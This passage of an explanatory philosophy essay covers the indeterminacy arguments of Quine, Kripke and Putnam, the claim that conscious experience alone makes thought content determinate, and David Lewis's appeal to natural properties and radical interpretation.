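# Can Thoughts Have Definite Content Without Consciousness? Naturalness, Causal Theories and Teleosemantics as Rivals to Phenomenal Determinacy

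## Three arguments that the facts do not settle what we mean

The content of a mental state is what it represents. If a walker sees the grass move and thinks there is a rabbit nearby, the content of the thought is that there is a rabbit nearby. The thought is true if there is one and false if not. Words and maps also have content, and perhaps signals in a frog's brain do too. Metasemantics is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes a state or word represent rabbits rather than airplanes or nothing at all.

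Most people assume that the walker's thought has a definite subject. White says in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* that someone who thinks about rabbits seems clearly to be thinking about rabbits, and not about rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. A rabbit stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life, such as one second of it. An undetached rabbit part is a part still joined to the animal, such as an ear or a leg. A thought's content is determinate when the facts make it about one of these candidates rather than the others, ordinary vagueness aside.

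Between 1960 and 1982, the American philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the facts we would naturally cite to show what people mean fit many conflicting assignments of content equally well. Those facts include what people say, what they are disposed to say, and what they have in mind when they say it. Some philosophers have since concluded that only conscious experience can settle which assignment is correct, so a system without consciousness would have no determinate content. Others think something other than consciousness can settle it.

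### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating the language of a previously uncontacted people, with no interpreter or related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the class of sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. He accepted that the linguist has translated the one-word sentence correctly if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning.

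The indeterminacy arises when the linguist treats "gavagai" as a term, a word that is true of certain objects. It could be true of rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is one there are the others. Quine also suggested that it could refer to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to the abstract universal rabbithood. The same stimulations prompt assent on every reading. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

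The linguist cannot settle whether "gavagai" means rabbit or rabbit stage by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that. A rabbit seen at noon and again at one o'clock is one rabbit but two stages, so the answer would help if the linguist knew which native expression meant "is the same as". The evidence does not settle that either. If the linguist translates some expression as "is the same as", the speaker's answers will imply that gavagais are rabbits. If the linguist translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answers will imply that they are rabbit stages. Quine held that a translator could make similar compensating adjustments to plurals, articles and the rest of the grammar. Two complete translation manuals would then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.

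Quine never produced two such manuals. He admitted that doing so would mean translating the whole language a second time, and he rested his case on how few sentences the linguist can check directly. Critics have doubted that the adjustments for rabbit stages can be sustained. In the abstract of *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) states the idea sympathetically but claims only that the reinterpretation does not significantly change which sentences are true or false.

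In "Ontological Relativity", lectures of 1968, Quine turned to a method that leaves them with no change at all. A proxy function is a one-to-one function *f* that assigns to each object *x* another object *f*(*x*), its proxy. The interpreter applies it to the whole language at once:

- a name that referred to *a* now refers to *f*(*a*);
- a predicate that was true of the *F*s is now true of the proxies of the *F*s, and likewise for relations.

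*f*(*a*) is among the proxies of the *F*s exactly when *a* is among the *F*s, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built up with "not", "and", "every" and "some" keep theirs too, provided that "every" and "some" now range over the proxies. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), gives an example in which the proxy of each thing is the whole world minus that thing. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of whatever is left when one subtracts a tall object from the world. "Harry is tall" remains true. Speakers are also just as willing to assent to it, since they respond to whole sentences, which are true in the same circumstances as before.

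Quine allowed his linguist only behavioural evidence. Many philosophers reject that restriction, but lifting it does not obviously settle what we mean. White points out that rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts necessarily occur together and affect the senses in the same way, so whenever rabbits cause a thought, the others cause it too.

### Kripke's sum

Kripke reached a similar conclusion by way of arithmetic, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book that presents Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule as they had struck Kripke. Suppose that a woman has never yet added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. According to the sceptic she has been using the word for a different function, quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of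 Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives in Kripke's form:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and asks only what makes it true that her word "plus" stood for addition.

She may reply that she learned a general method: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. But her past use of "count" was limited too, and the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", an operation that gives a different answer from counting when heaps are large. Any further rule she uses to interpret the earlier one can be reinterpreted in the same way.

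A more promising reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125, even if she had never seen the problem before. Perhaps meaning addition is just being disposed to give sums. Kripke raised three objections to this proposal.

One objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did. The defender may reply that she would give the sum under ideal conditions, with a far bigger brain and a far longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person changed in this way would do, and that she might go mad. If the defender adds that under these conditions she carries out her intention to add, the account assumes an intention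 with the content of addition, which it was supposed to explain.

Another difficulty is explaining error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a man who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. He has made a mistake, but if his dispositions fix what he means, then he means some other function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, and his answer is correct.

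The remaining difficulty, which Kripke thought the deepest, is that meaning is normative. If the woman means addition by "plus", she *should* answer 125, whether or not she will. A disposition is a fact about what she would do, and it is hard to see how that could make any answer the one she should give.

One of these objections can fail while the others hold. The finitude and error objections rely on the requirement that whatever gives a word its meaning must determine which uses of it are correct, and almost everyone accepts this. The normativity objection also requires that meaning create genuine "oughts". Philosophers have long disputed that claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who deny it. Someone who agrees with them avoids the normativity objection but must still account for very large numbers and for the man who forgets to carry.

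Kripke's argument about the word "plus" applies equally to the thought behind it because, as Paul Boghossian has observed, the argument does not depend on the content being carried by words. Kripke's sceptic also rejects the idea that meaning addition is a special experience with its own felt quality, which matters for anyone who hopes that consciousness will settle the question. The sceptic says less about theories that interpret a person's words and attitudes together. *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* notes that Kripke aimed mainly at views that tie each word to its own dispositions, although his colleague David Lewis had already defended a holistic alternative.

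### Putnam's permutations

Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) begins from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in mathematical logic. A model of a theory is an interpretation on which all of its sentences are true. The theorem states that if a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", has a model and a countable vocabulary, it also has a countable model, one whose objects can be put in a list. Set theory includes a proof that the real numbers cannot be listed, yet it has a model in which the things that play the part of the real numbers can be listed. This does not contradict the proof, because the list lies outside the model. The axioms therefore do not single out the sets that mathematicians take themselves to be discussing.

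Putnam extended the result from set theory to everything people believe. He distinguished two kinds of constraint on interpretation. Theoretical constraints, as Azzouni describes them, are usually a set of sentences whose truth values are held fixed, while operational constraints come from measurement and observation. Even if people could measure countably many physical magnitudes as finely as they liked, there would still be a countable model that gave every magnitude its right value. Putnam concluded that the total use of a language does not fix a single intended interpretation. Some sentences may even lack a settled truth value. One example is the axiom V = L, according to which every set can be built up by a certain step-by-step procedure. The logician Kurt Gödel thought it false, but Putnam proved that it is true in a model that agrees with every measurement anyone could make.

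In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam used a simpler device that needs no set theory, a permutation of the objects in a domain. A permutation is a proxy function whose proxies are the same objects in a different order. In Putnam's own example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. A world with only three objects is enough to show how this works. It contains a rabbit named "Hazel", a dog named "Rex" and an oak tree named "Oak", and Rex is chasing Hazel. The permutation sends Hazel to Rex, Rex to the oak, and the oak to Hazel.

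| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Hazel" | Hazel | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the oak |
| "Oak" | the oak | Hazel |
| "is a rabbit" | true of Hazel | true of Rex |
| "is an animal" | true of Hazel and Rex | true of Rex and the oak |
| "chases" | holds from Rex to Hazel | holds from the oak to Rex |

"Hazel is a rabbit" was true because "is a rabbit" applied to Hazel. On the new interpretation, "Hazel" refers to Rex and the predicate applies to Rex, so the sentence is still true. "Rex is a rabbit" is still false, because "Rex" now refers to the oak and the predicate does not apply to the oak. "Rex chases Hazel" is true on both interpretations. "Every rabbit is an animal" is still true because Rex, now the only "rabbit", is one of the two "animals". "Something is not an animal" was true because of the oak and is now true because of Hazel. Three objects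 allow six permutations, and so five rivals to the ordinary interpretation. Ten objects allow more than three and a half million permutations.

On the new interpretation, "chases" stands for an artificial relation, which the oak bears to Rex because Rex is chasing Hazel. "Rex chases Hazel" is therefore true on this interpretation even though no tree is chasing a dog. If Rex gives up, the sentence becomes false on both interpretations at once. Putnam used reinterpretations of this kind to show that the agreement holds in every possible situation. Even someone who knew exactly when each whole sentence would be true could not work out from that what its words refer to.

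The obvious objection is that Rex has nothing to do with how people use the name "Hazel", or that the new reading of "chases" is too contrived to be what anyone means. Both objections add a constraint on interpretation, and Putnam held that any such constraint is just more theory that needs interpreting. Lewis rejected this reply, as did Stalnaker (2004) in *Lewis on Intentionality*.

### Missing evidence, vague boundaries and missing facts

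Indeterminate content would differ from unknown content because there would be no fact to discover. Nobody will ever know how many rabbits lived in Kent on a given day in 1400, but there was some number. In Quine's example, the linguist's guess that the sentence "Gavagai" matches the sentence "Rabbit" is a real hypothesis, which may be mistaken. But when the linguist chooses between rabbits and rabbit stages, Quine holds that there is no longer "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". Kripke's sceptic grants the woman perfect recall and full access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, so if she still cannot cite what made "plus" mean addition, ignorance is not the reason.

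Even if behaviour, dispositions and true sentences leave open what we mean, some other fact might settle it. To conclude that nothing settles it, one must rule out any such fact. Quine accepted that conclusion. Kripke called it insane and intolerable, and looked for a way to keep talk of meaning without it. Putnam took his result as a reason to give up the view that truth is correspondence to a world independent of how people verify their claims. Those who defend determinate content without accepting any of these responses have to find a further fact that settles it, or show that behaviour, dispositions or true sentences settle more than Quine, Kripke and Putnam allowed.

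Radical indeterminacy, in which wildly different assignments of content are equally correct, is also very different from vagueness. The word "rabbit" is vague because there is no exact moment in evolution at which the first rabbit was born, and no exact point at which a shed hair stops being part of the animal. Different ways of making the word precise would give different results in these borderline cases, but Hazel would be a rabbit on all of them. The candidate meanings in Quine's example have no clear cases in common. A rabbit, for instance, lives for years, while a rabbit stage lasts for a second. Quine warned readers not to confuse his thesis with the platitude that a text has more than one good translation, because each of his rival translation manuals would rule out translations that the other prescribes. Any theory of content can accept vagueness in the walker's thought.

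### What an answer has to achieve

A successful answer must assign thoughts and words their ordinary meanings. A theory on which the walker's thought was definitely about rabbit stages, or "plus" definitely stood for quaddition, would make content determinate but get it wrong. A successful answer must also not rely on content it has not yet explained. The appeal to ideal conditions failed this requirement because it relied on the woman's intention to add, and an account of "rabbit" that relied on the walker's intention to refer to whole animals would fail for the same reason.

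Ruling out rabbit stages and quaddition by stipulation does not settle what is meant either. Quine acknowledged that working linguists prefer to match short words with conspicuous whole objects, and would therefore readily translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". He accepted this habit as long as nobody mistook it for a law about the speakers. A theorist's stipulation likewise records a preference among interpretations, and the theorist still has to say what about the walker or the world makes the preferred one correct. To rival the appeal to consciousness, the answer must cite a fact that could hold of a system with no experience.

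## The argument that only consciousness makes content definite

Quine's linguist has only behavioural evidence, which cannot distinguish a speaker who means rabbits by "rabbit" from one who means rabbit stages. The speaker seems better placed, since she knows that she means rabbits and did not learn this by watching herself talk. Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, used this point against Quine. He argued that each of us knows from our own case that the two meanings differ, so Quine must have left something out.

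Knowing what one means does not explain what makes one mean it. Horgan and Tienson (2002) proposed that experience makes a thought's content definite. They thought it plainly false that it could be indeterminate whether a person is thinking that rabbits have tails or that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets", because what it is like to think the one differs from what it is like to think the other. In a 2007 paper with George Graham, which Pautz quotes in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, they wrote that "content identity or determinacy is fixed phenomenally", meaning by the felt character of the thought. Galen Strawson answered the question of how experience could ever make content determinate with "It just can", and offered this as the correct reply to Kripke's problem about addition too.

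Phenomenal determinacy is the view that conscious experience, and nothing else, makes the content of thought determinate.

### The premises and the corollary

The argument for phenomenal determinacy runs as follows:

1. Some thoughts have determinate content.
2. The facts that do not involve conscious experience leave the content of these thoughts undetermined.
3. Conscious experience determines it.
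4. So determinate content depends on conscious experience.

Quine rejected the first premise. Pitt answers in *The Quality of Thought* (2024) that if we could not tell the content *rabbit* from the content *rabbit stage*, indeterminacy would not strike us as a problem. A follower of Quine might say that we can tell the two expressions apart even though neither has a settled referent. But those who think that naturalness, causes or biological functions fix content also accept the first premise, so we can grant it.

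Graham, Horgan and Tienson state the second premise more strongly, as a claim about all physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) points out that this version leads to dualism. If all the physical facts leave content open and consciousness settles it, then consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Graham and his co-authors acknowledged the connection with dualism. The wording above is weaker, so someone who thinks that consciousness is a physical process can accept it.

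The conclusion also requires that only experience could settle content if the other facts don't. Some philosophers hold that facts about content are basic and that neither physics nor experience explains them. Pautz thinks sensory experience is enough when combined with facts about how mental states function, so thinking needs no special experience of its own. Graham, Horgan and Tienson, however, write that if physical facts cannot settle content, "all that's left as a mode of individuation is phenomenological individuation".

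If the argument succeeds, a system without experience has no determinate content of its own. It could still get determinate content from people, as printed sentences on many views get their meaning from the intentions of those who use them. It could also have indeterminate content of its own. Pitt concedes that unconscious states may carry information, or even represent things in some sense, but holds that what they represent is either indeterminate or not the kind of thing anyone could think or judge.

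The corollary depends on the second premise. *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* (Bailey and Richards 2013) shows why the third is not enough. Horgan and Tienson argue that any two creatures with exactly the same experiences share a kind of content. This implies nothing about a philosophical zombie, a creature physically just like a person but with no experience, because the zombie does not share the person's experiences. It could still have the same content from some other source. The general theory that all content comes from consciousness does not automatically rule this out either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia formulates it, the theory covers only mental states that actually exist, and merely possible creatures might have content of another kind.

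### What it is like to think

There is something it is like to taste an apple or feel a pain. Cognitive phenomenology is what it is like to think, apart from any mental pictures, inner speech, sensations or emotions that accompany the thought. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists.

Horgan and Tienson ask the reader to hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit and then about going to visit them. The sound is the same, but they say the experience is different. Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands the language. Horgan and Tienson also describe someone in a workshop who, while deep in a conversation about philosophy, reaches for a tool that is out of sight in a cabinet. They say there is something it is like to think that the tool is in that cabinet, even though the person has not put the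 thought into words.

Sceptics say imagery can account for these differences. Someone who hears the sentence about relatives might picture guests on the sofa the first time and a long drive the second. Angela Mendelovici tried to exclude this explanation with a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose one person, who wrongly calls chiliagons "megagons", thinks about a chiliagon while looking at it. Another person thinks about a megagon while looking at it. Their mental pictures and inner words could match, so any remaining difference in experience would have to come from what they are thinking. But because the comparison is between two people, neither can check by introspection whether a difference remains.

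Robert Wilson reported the opposite kind of case. Wilson thought that George Bush was president and had images and sounds from a televised speech. After a break, Wilson had the same thought again and noticed no such images or sounds. A defender can reply that different experiences may fix the same content, but phenomenal determinacy cannot allow the same experience of thinking to fit several contents.

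Even if thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, it follows only that they are two kinds of thought, not which one is about rabbits. An interpreter who swapped the two contents would still assign different contents to different experiences. The third premise therefore has to be that an experience of a given kind could not have had any other content. Pautz's version is that, for at least some of the felt characters that thoughts have, there is a single content such that, necessarily, anyone whose state has that character is thinking that content.

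The special experience of meaning addition that Kripke's sceptic dismissed was a raw feel, like a depression that is not about anything. Nobody could work out from such a feeling what to answer when asked for 68 + 57. Defenders of cognitive phenomenology reply that the experience of thinking is itself about something. Pitt goes further and identifies concepts with types of experience. On this view, if the concepts of addition and quaddition are different, they are different types of experience, and a person can tell by introspection which one she is having. Pitt cites Philip Goff and Strawson as giving similar answers.

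To support the claim that experience has built-in content, Horgan and Tienson compare a person who sees a picture hanging crooked with a brain in a vat that has always had exactly the same experiences as that person. Both experiences are accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the subject, although the brain is not looking at anything. They extend this to the belief that a picture behind one is crooked, and then to thoughts such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner. Bailey and Richards doubt that the extension works, because two people might have the same fleeting image of a plate of meatloaf while one believes that dinner will be meatloaf and the other is thinking that soy loaf is a healthy snack. Horgan and Tienson can reply that the two also differ in cognitive phenomenology. The case then counts against them only if cognitive phenomenology does not exist or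 does not fix content.

Most defenders think experience fixes only part of a thought's content. Horgan and Tienson imagine a distant planet where the things people call "cats" are robots. Someone there could have the same experiences as a person on Earth, and both would be thinking of small furry creatures of a certain kind, but their surroundings would determine which kind. On this view, the walker's experience excludes rabbit stages and rabbit parts, while the walker's surroundings help make the thought about rabbits rather than another animal that looks the same. Strawson similarly says that experience determines what a thought is about "in causal context", except for subjects like the number 2. Pitt holds that experience fixes content without help from the surroundings.

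None of this explains how a particular experience fixes a particular content, and critics say the view needs a brute law for each pairing of experience and content. Horgan and Graham called the detailed development of their account "an agenda item for the future". White, who favours the approach, says its claims to have resolved indeterminacy are still largely programmatic.

### An argument by elimination

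Even if experience fixes the content of the walker's thought, something else might also be able to fix it. Defenders of the second premise therefore have to show that every alternative fails.

Pitt examines several theories that try to explain definite content without consciousness. Causes do not separate rabbits from rabbit stages, and when a cow causes a thought, so do light and activity in the retina. Pitt grants that biological function rules out some of the unwanted candidates but argues that natural selection cannot favor one property over another when the two necessarily occur together. Another theory says that a concept gets its content from its role in inference. Pitt objects that this is backwards, because the inferences we draw depend on what our concepts already mean. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, accepts that inferential role helps to distinguish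 one thought from another but finds it "too blank" to capture how a person conceives of things.

Pitt's survey does not include Lewis's naturalness. Pitt also says it would be rash to declare the causal and functional theories defunct, and that some natural relation other than causation might do better. Pautz similarly objects that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute the published answers to Quine and Kripke one by one nor give a general reason why all of them must fail. Pautz makes this objection despite having described the whole causal programme as stagnant. The programme's poor record is some evidence for the second premise, but it is mostly evidence about one family of theories.

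A general reason to think that only consciousness can make content definite would make it unnecessary to refute each rival theory separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a possible reason, which is that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But what the Martian could work out depends on which theory of content is true. If naturalness helps to fix content, a Martian who knew this and knew which properties were natural might well get the answer. Anyone who is certain that the Martian would fail must already have rejected that theory.

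The second premise covers every fact that does not involve consciousness, so it would be refuted by a single theory that explains how such facts fix the ordinary contents of human concepts, even if all other theories failed. Experience might still fix content too, but determinate content would not depend on it.

A rival could also succeed for some concepts and fail for others. Suppose that causes and naturalness together made "rabbit" determinate but could not determine whether we mean addition or quaddition. The argument would then show at most that we need consciousness to think determinately about addition. A system without experience could still have determinate thoughts about rabbits.

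### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

While asleep, the walker still believes that rabbits have tails. This belief is not an experience, so phenomenal determinacy seems to imply that it has no determinate content. Defenders have responded in several ways, and their responses affect the corollary. If a belief can have determinate content while nobody is experiencing it, perhaps a state of a system that never experiences anything can too.

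Searle held that an unconscious belief has content because it could cause a conscious thought. He thought that every thought presents its subject under some aspect. Thinking of Venus as the evening star differs from thinking of it as the morning star, and Searle argued that no fact about neurons could make that difference. Declan Smithies holds a related view that a belief gets its content from the conscious judgements it disposes a person to make. On both accounts, the sleeping walker has a belief about rabbits, but a system that could never be conscious does not.

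Pitt replies to Searle with a dilemma. If the unconscious brain state already presents rabbits under an aspect, it can do so without consciousness. If it does not, the belief has no content, because the power to produce a thought that presents rabbits under an aspect is not the same as presenting them that way. Horgan and Graham raise a different difficulty, about beliefs so deeply repressed that they could never become conscious.

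Horgan and Graham consider another way in which unconscious beliefs might get their content. A person's conscious thoughts would serve as anchor points, and each unconscious state would have whatever content made sense of its causal connections with them. A system without experience has no anchor points, so its states could not get content this way. Even for people, the proposal works only if a single interpretation fits all the connections best, and Horgan and Graham recognise that this is a problem.

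Uriah Kriegel's account is harder to confine to conscious creatures. Kriegel says that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. The account relies on the interpreter's consciousness, and the interpreter need only be possible. Kriegel's formula, as Pitt quotes it, does not require the state to belong to a conscious creature, so it seems to allow a system without experience to have derived content. That content might still be indeterminate. If the facts about the system favour neither rabbits nor rabbit stages, the interpreter has no basis for choosing between them. Pitt also objects that different possible interpreters could ascribe different contents.

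Pitt rejects all these compromises. If content consists of experience, a state without experience cannot acquire content from its effects or from an interpreter, just as someone is not in pain merely because they can be interpreted as being in pain. Pitt sees only two remaining options. The first is that we have experiences of which we are not conscious. Pitt considers blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex correctly guess the features of things they report not seeing, and finds the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. The second is that unconscious states have no content, and that formal processes in the brain take us from one contentful conscious thought to the next. Pitt compares such brain states to the states of a hard drive, which are not themselves photographs. Strawson has also written that "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state". If unconscious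 states have no content, derived content cannot weaken the corollary, but the sleeping walker is then in no state that represents rabbits as having tails.

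## Lewis on natural properties, the content of minds and the meaning of words

David Lewis held that the world helps settle what we mean. On his view, some candidate contents are better suited than others to be thought about or referred to, because they match real similarities among things. The proposal does not rely on facts about experience. Lewis applied it to thought and language in two papers of the early 1980s, but philosophers still disagree about whether he accepted it for language.

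### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) uses the word "property" for any class of things, actual or merely possible. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including donkeys that might have existed but never did. A class can have any members, so one property belongs only to the Eiffel Tower, Lake Geneva and every left shoe. Any two things, however different they are, have infinitely many properties in common, so sharing a property does not by itself make them alike.

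Lewis concluded that a small minority of properties must be special. Things that share these natural properties resemble each other, and the properties also account for what things can cause. The perfectly natural properties are the most basic, and Lewis thought that physics discovers them. His examples were mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, they are all equally natural and nothing is more natural. Lewis left open what makes a property natural. Perhaps there is a universal, a single entity wholly present in each thing that has the property, or perhaps naturalness is a basic fact with no further explanation. He insisted only that the distinction between natural and other properties is objective and does not depend on our interests.

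Most properties that people talk about are natural only to some degree. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) holds that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects it to the perfectly natural properties. From most to least natural, he ranks being silver, being metal, being green and being grue.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the term "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. An emerald that a jeweller examined yesterday is grue, and so is a sapphire that will stay underground until 2200, although the two stones differ in colour. Green is far from perfectly natural, since a physical definition of it would have to cover leaves, paint and traffic lights. But a definition of grue would have to define both green and blue and add the date.

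Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2100 and green otherwise. Goodman pointed out that a person who began with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". On Lewis's measure, green is still more natural than grue, because the definitions start from the perfectly natural properties and not from the words of any language.

Naturalness also distinguishes some objects from others. Lewis compares his cat, Bruce, with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but hardly at all at the edge of the chunk. Bruce is therefore more "eligible", Lewis's word for well suited to be a content or referent.

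### Interpreting Karl

Lewis set out his theory of mind before he made any use of natural properties. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his whole history, and how he would behave in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. Lewis uses the interpreter only to ask how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. On this view, known as interpretationism, a subject's beliefs and desires are those that the best overall interpretation assigns, whether or not anyone ever works out that interpretation.

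Lewis proposed six constraints on interpretation, and two of them govern beliefs and desires directly. The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires assigned to Karl, the person being interpreted, give him good reasons for his bodily movements. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has led. If his evidence was misleading, the interpreter should assign him the errors a reasonable person would have made. Lewis took both principles from common-sense psychology and thought that such principles define what beliefs and desires are.

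The order in which Lewis preferred to apply the constraints matters for the later dispute. The interpreter first settles what Karl believes and wants, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then works out what Karl's sentences mean. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, for instance, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, should expect the same of other speakers, and should come to believe there is a lion when someone else says it. The rules that assign meanings to sentences should also be reasonably simple.

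Lewis accepted that these constraints would leave some things open. Quine's examples persuaded him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what the individual words mean. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still assign Karl different beliefs and desires. He wrote that if someone proved the known constraints allowed this, it would show that there were more constraints to find.

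### Soup, mud and kangaroos

In the last part of *New Work*, Lewis returned to the problem and argued that rational behaviour and perception do not rule out even preposterous interpretations. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup in a restaurant. The obvious explanation is that she wants soup and believes that ordering it will get her some. But she would also order soup if she wanted a saucer of mud and believed that this was how to get one. An interpreter who assigns her different desires can almost always make up for the change by assigning her different beliefs.

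Mary's perceptions narrow the choice of interpretation. When soup causes certain visual states in her, an interpretation should normally assign her the belief that there is soup in front of her. If she had wanted mud, she would be disappointed and might send the bowl back. Instead she eats the soup and orders it again the next day, so the hypothesis that she wanted mud needs further adjustments.

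Suppose, however, that Mary wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and believes that the restaurant serves this. She will never see anything that conflicts with her belief. She may say that she wants ordinary mushroom soup, but an interpreter can claim that by "ordinary mushroom soup" she means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

Lewis gave a general argument that such interpretations fit. He represented an interpretation by two functions. *C* gives the probability that the subject assigns to each possible world before receiving any evidence, and *V* gives the desirability of each world for the subject. For an act *A* and evidence *E*, the expected value is

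value of *A* = the sum, over all worlds *w*, of *C*(*w* | *A* and *E*) × *V*(*w*)

The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence Mary received, she would perform an act whose expected value was at least as high as that of any alternative. Now take two worlds in which Mary orders the soup and in which all her evidence and behaviour are exactly alike. With some invented numbers, the ordinary interpretation and its rival might look like this:

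| If Mary orders | Ordinary: probability | Ordinary: desirability | Rival: probability | Rival: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup stays soup | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| It becomes a kangaroo when unobserved | 0.01 | −10 | 0.99 | 10 |

On the ordinary interpretation, the value of ordering is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. The rival swaps the two rows, so it gives the same total. If not ordering has a value of 0, both interpretations explain why Mary orders. New evidence will not favour one interpretation over the other, because she would receive the same evidence in both worlds. Lewis showed that the values of any such pair of worlds can be swapped without affecting fit. He admitted that his model left out a good deal, including intentions and the limits of people's logical ability, but conjectured that a more realistic model would allow the same kind of swap.

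We must therefore use charity to choose between the two interpretations of Mary. A rule that reasonable people expect unobserved things to be like observed ones excludes nothing unless some similarities count for more than others. The kangaroo soup stays the same in one respect, since it always has the property of being soup if someone is observing it and a kangaroo if not. Likewise, someone who expects all emeralds to be grue expects the unexamined ones to be like the examined ones in being grue.

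Lewis used naturalness to choose between interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires. He argued that charity favours interpretations on which people believe that things are green rather than grue. It also favours a basic desire for long life over a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. Being soup is more natural than being soup if observed and otherwise a kangaroo, so it is the more eligible content for Mary's desire. This is only a presumption. A person can have a very strange desire, but only if something about them fits the ordinary interpretation badly.

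Lewis held that being fairly natural is part of what it takes for something to be the content of a thought. He was not claiming to have discovered that people happen to think mostly about natural properties, since to discover that, one would already need to know what they were thinking about. He argued that our thoughts have fairly definite content and that nobody knows how the facts could determine it if all properties were equally eligible. This supports the search for a further constraint, but it does not show that naturalness is the right one. Horgan and Tienson could accept that behaviour and perception do not fully determine content and say that experience determines the rest.

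Schwarz doubts that naturalness plays much of a role here. Mud is about as natural as soup, so the reason for not interpreting Mary as wanting mud must be that people do not normally have a basic desire for it. Perhaps a similar principle about what people normally want would exclude kangaroo soup too. Schwarz recognises that such principles cannot simply require Mary's desires to resemble ours, since a theory meant to explain content cannot presuppose the content of our desires. He proposes instead to state the principles one by one, for example that people do not have a basic desire for mud. But the list of strange desires is endless, and it is hard to see what they have in common other than the unnaturalness of their objects. Lewis's principle covers them all without referring to anyone's mind.

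In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also changes what the interpreter interprets. The best interpretation is now the one that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, which includes other people and the ways they might have been. Lewis draws an analogy with a defective mass-produced calculator. If an internal state stores a number in register 17 in calculators of that model, it does so in the defective one too, even if the defect stops the state from having its usual effects. Lewis acknowledges that several interpretations might tie for best, or that it might be unclear which kind is Karl's. Karl's attitudes would then be indeterminate to the extent that the leading interpretations disagreed.

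### Total theory and the meaning of words

*Putnam's Paradox* is about language. Putnam had argued that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false. Lewis found this conclusion incredible and traced it to an account of reference he called global descriptivism.

Global descriptivism extends a familiar idea about how new words get their referents. A detective uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If one person committed them, the name refers to that person. This works because "murder" and the detective's other words already have meanings. Global descriptivism treats the whole vocabulary the same way, except perhaps for logical words such as "every" and "not". On this view, our words refer to whatever would make our total theory (everything we accept about the world) true, or as nearly true as possible.

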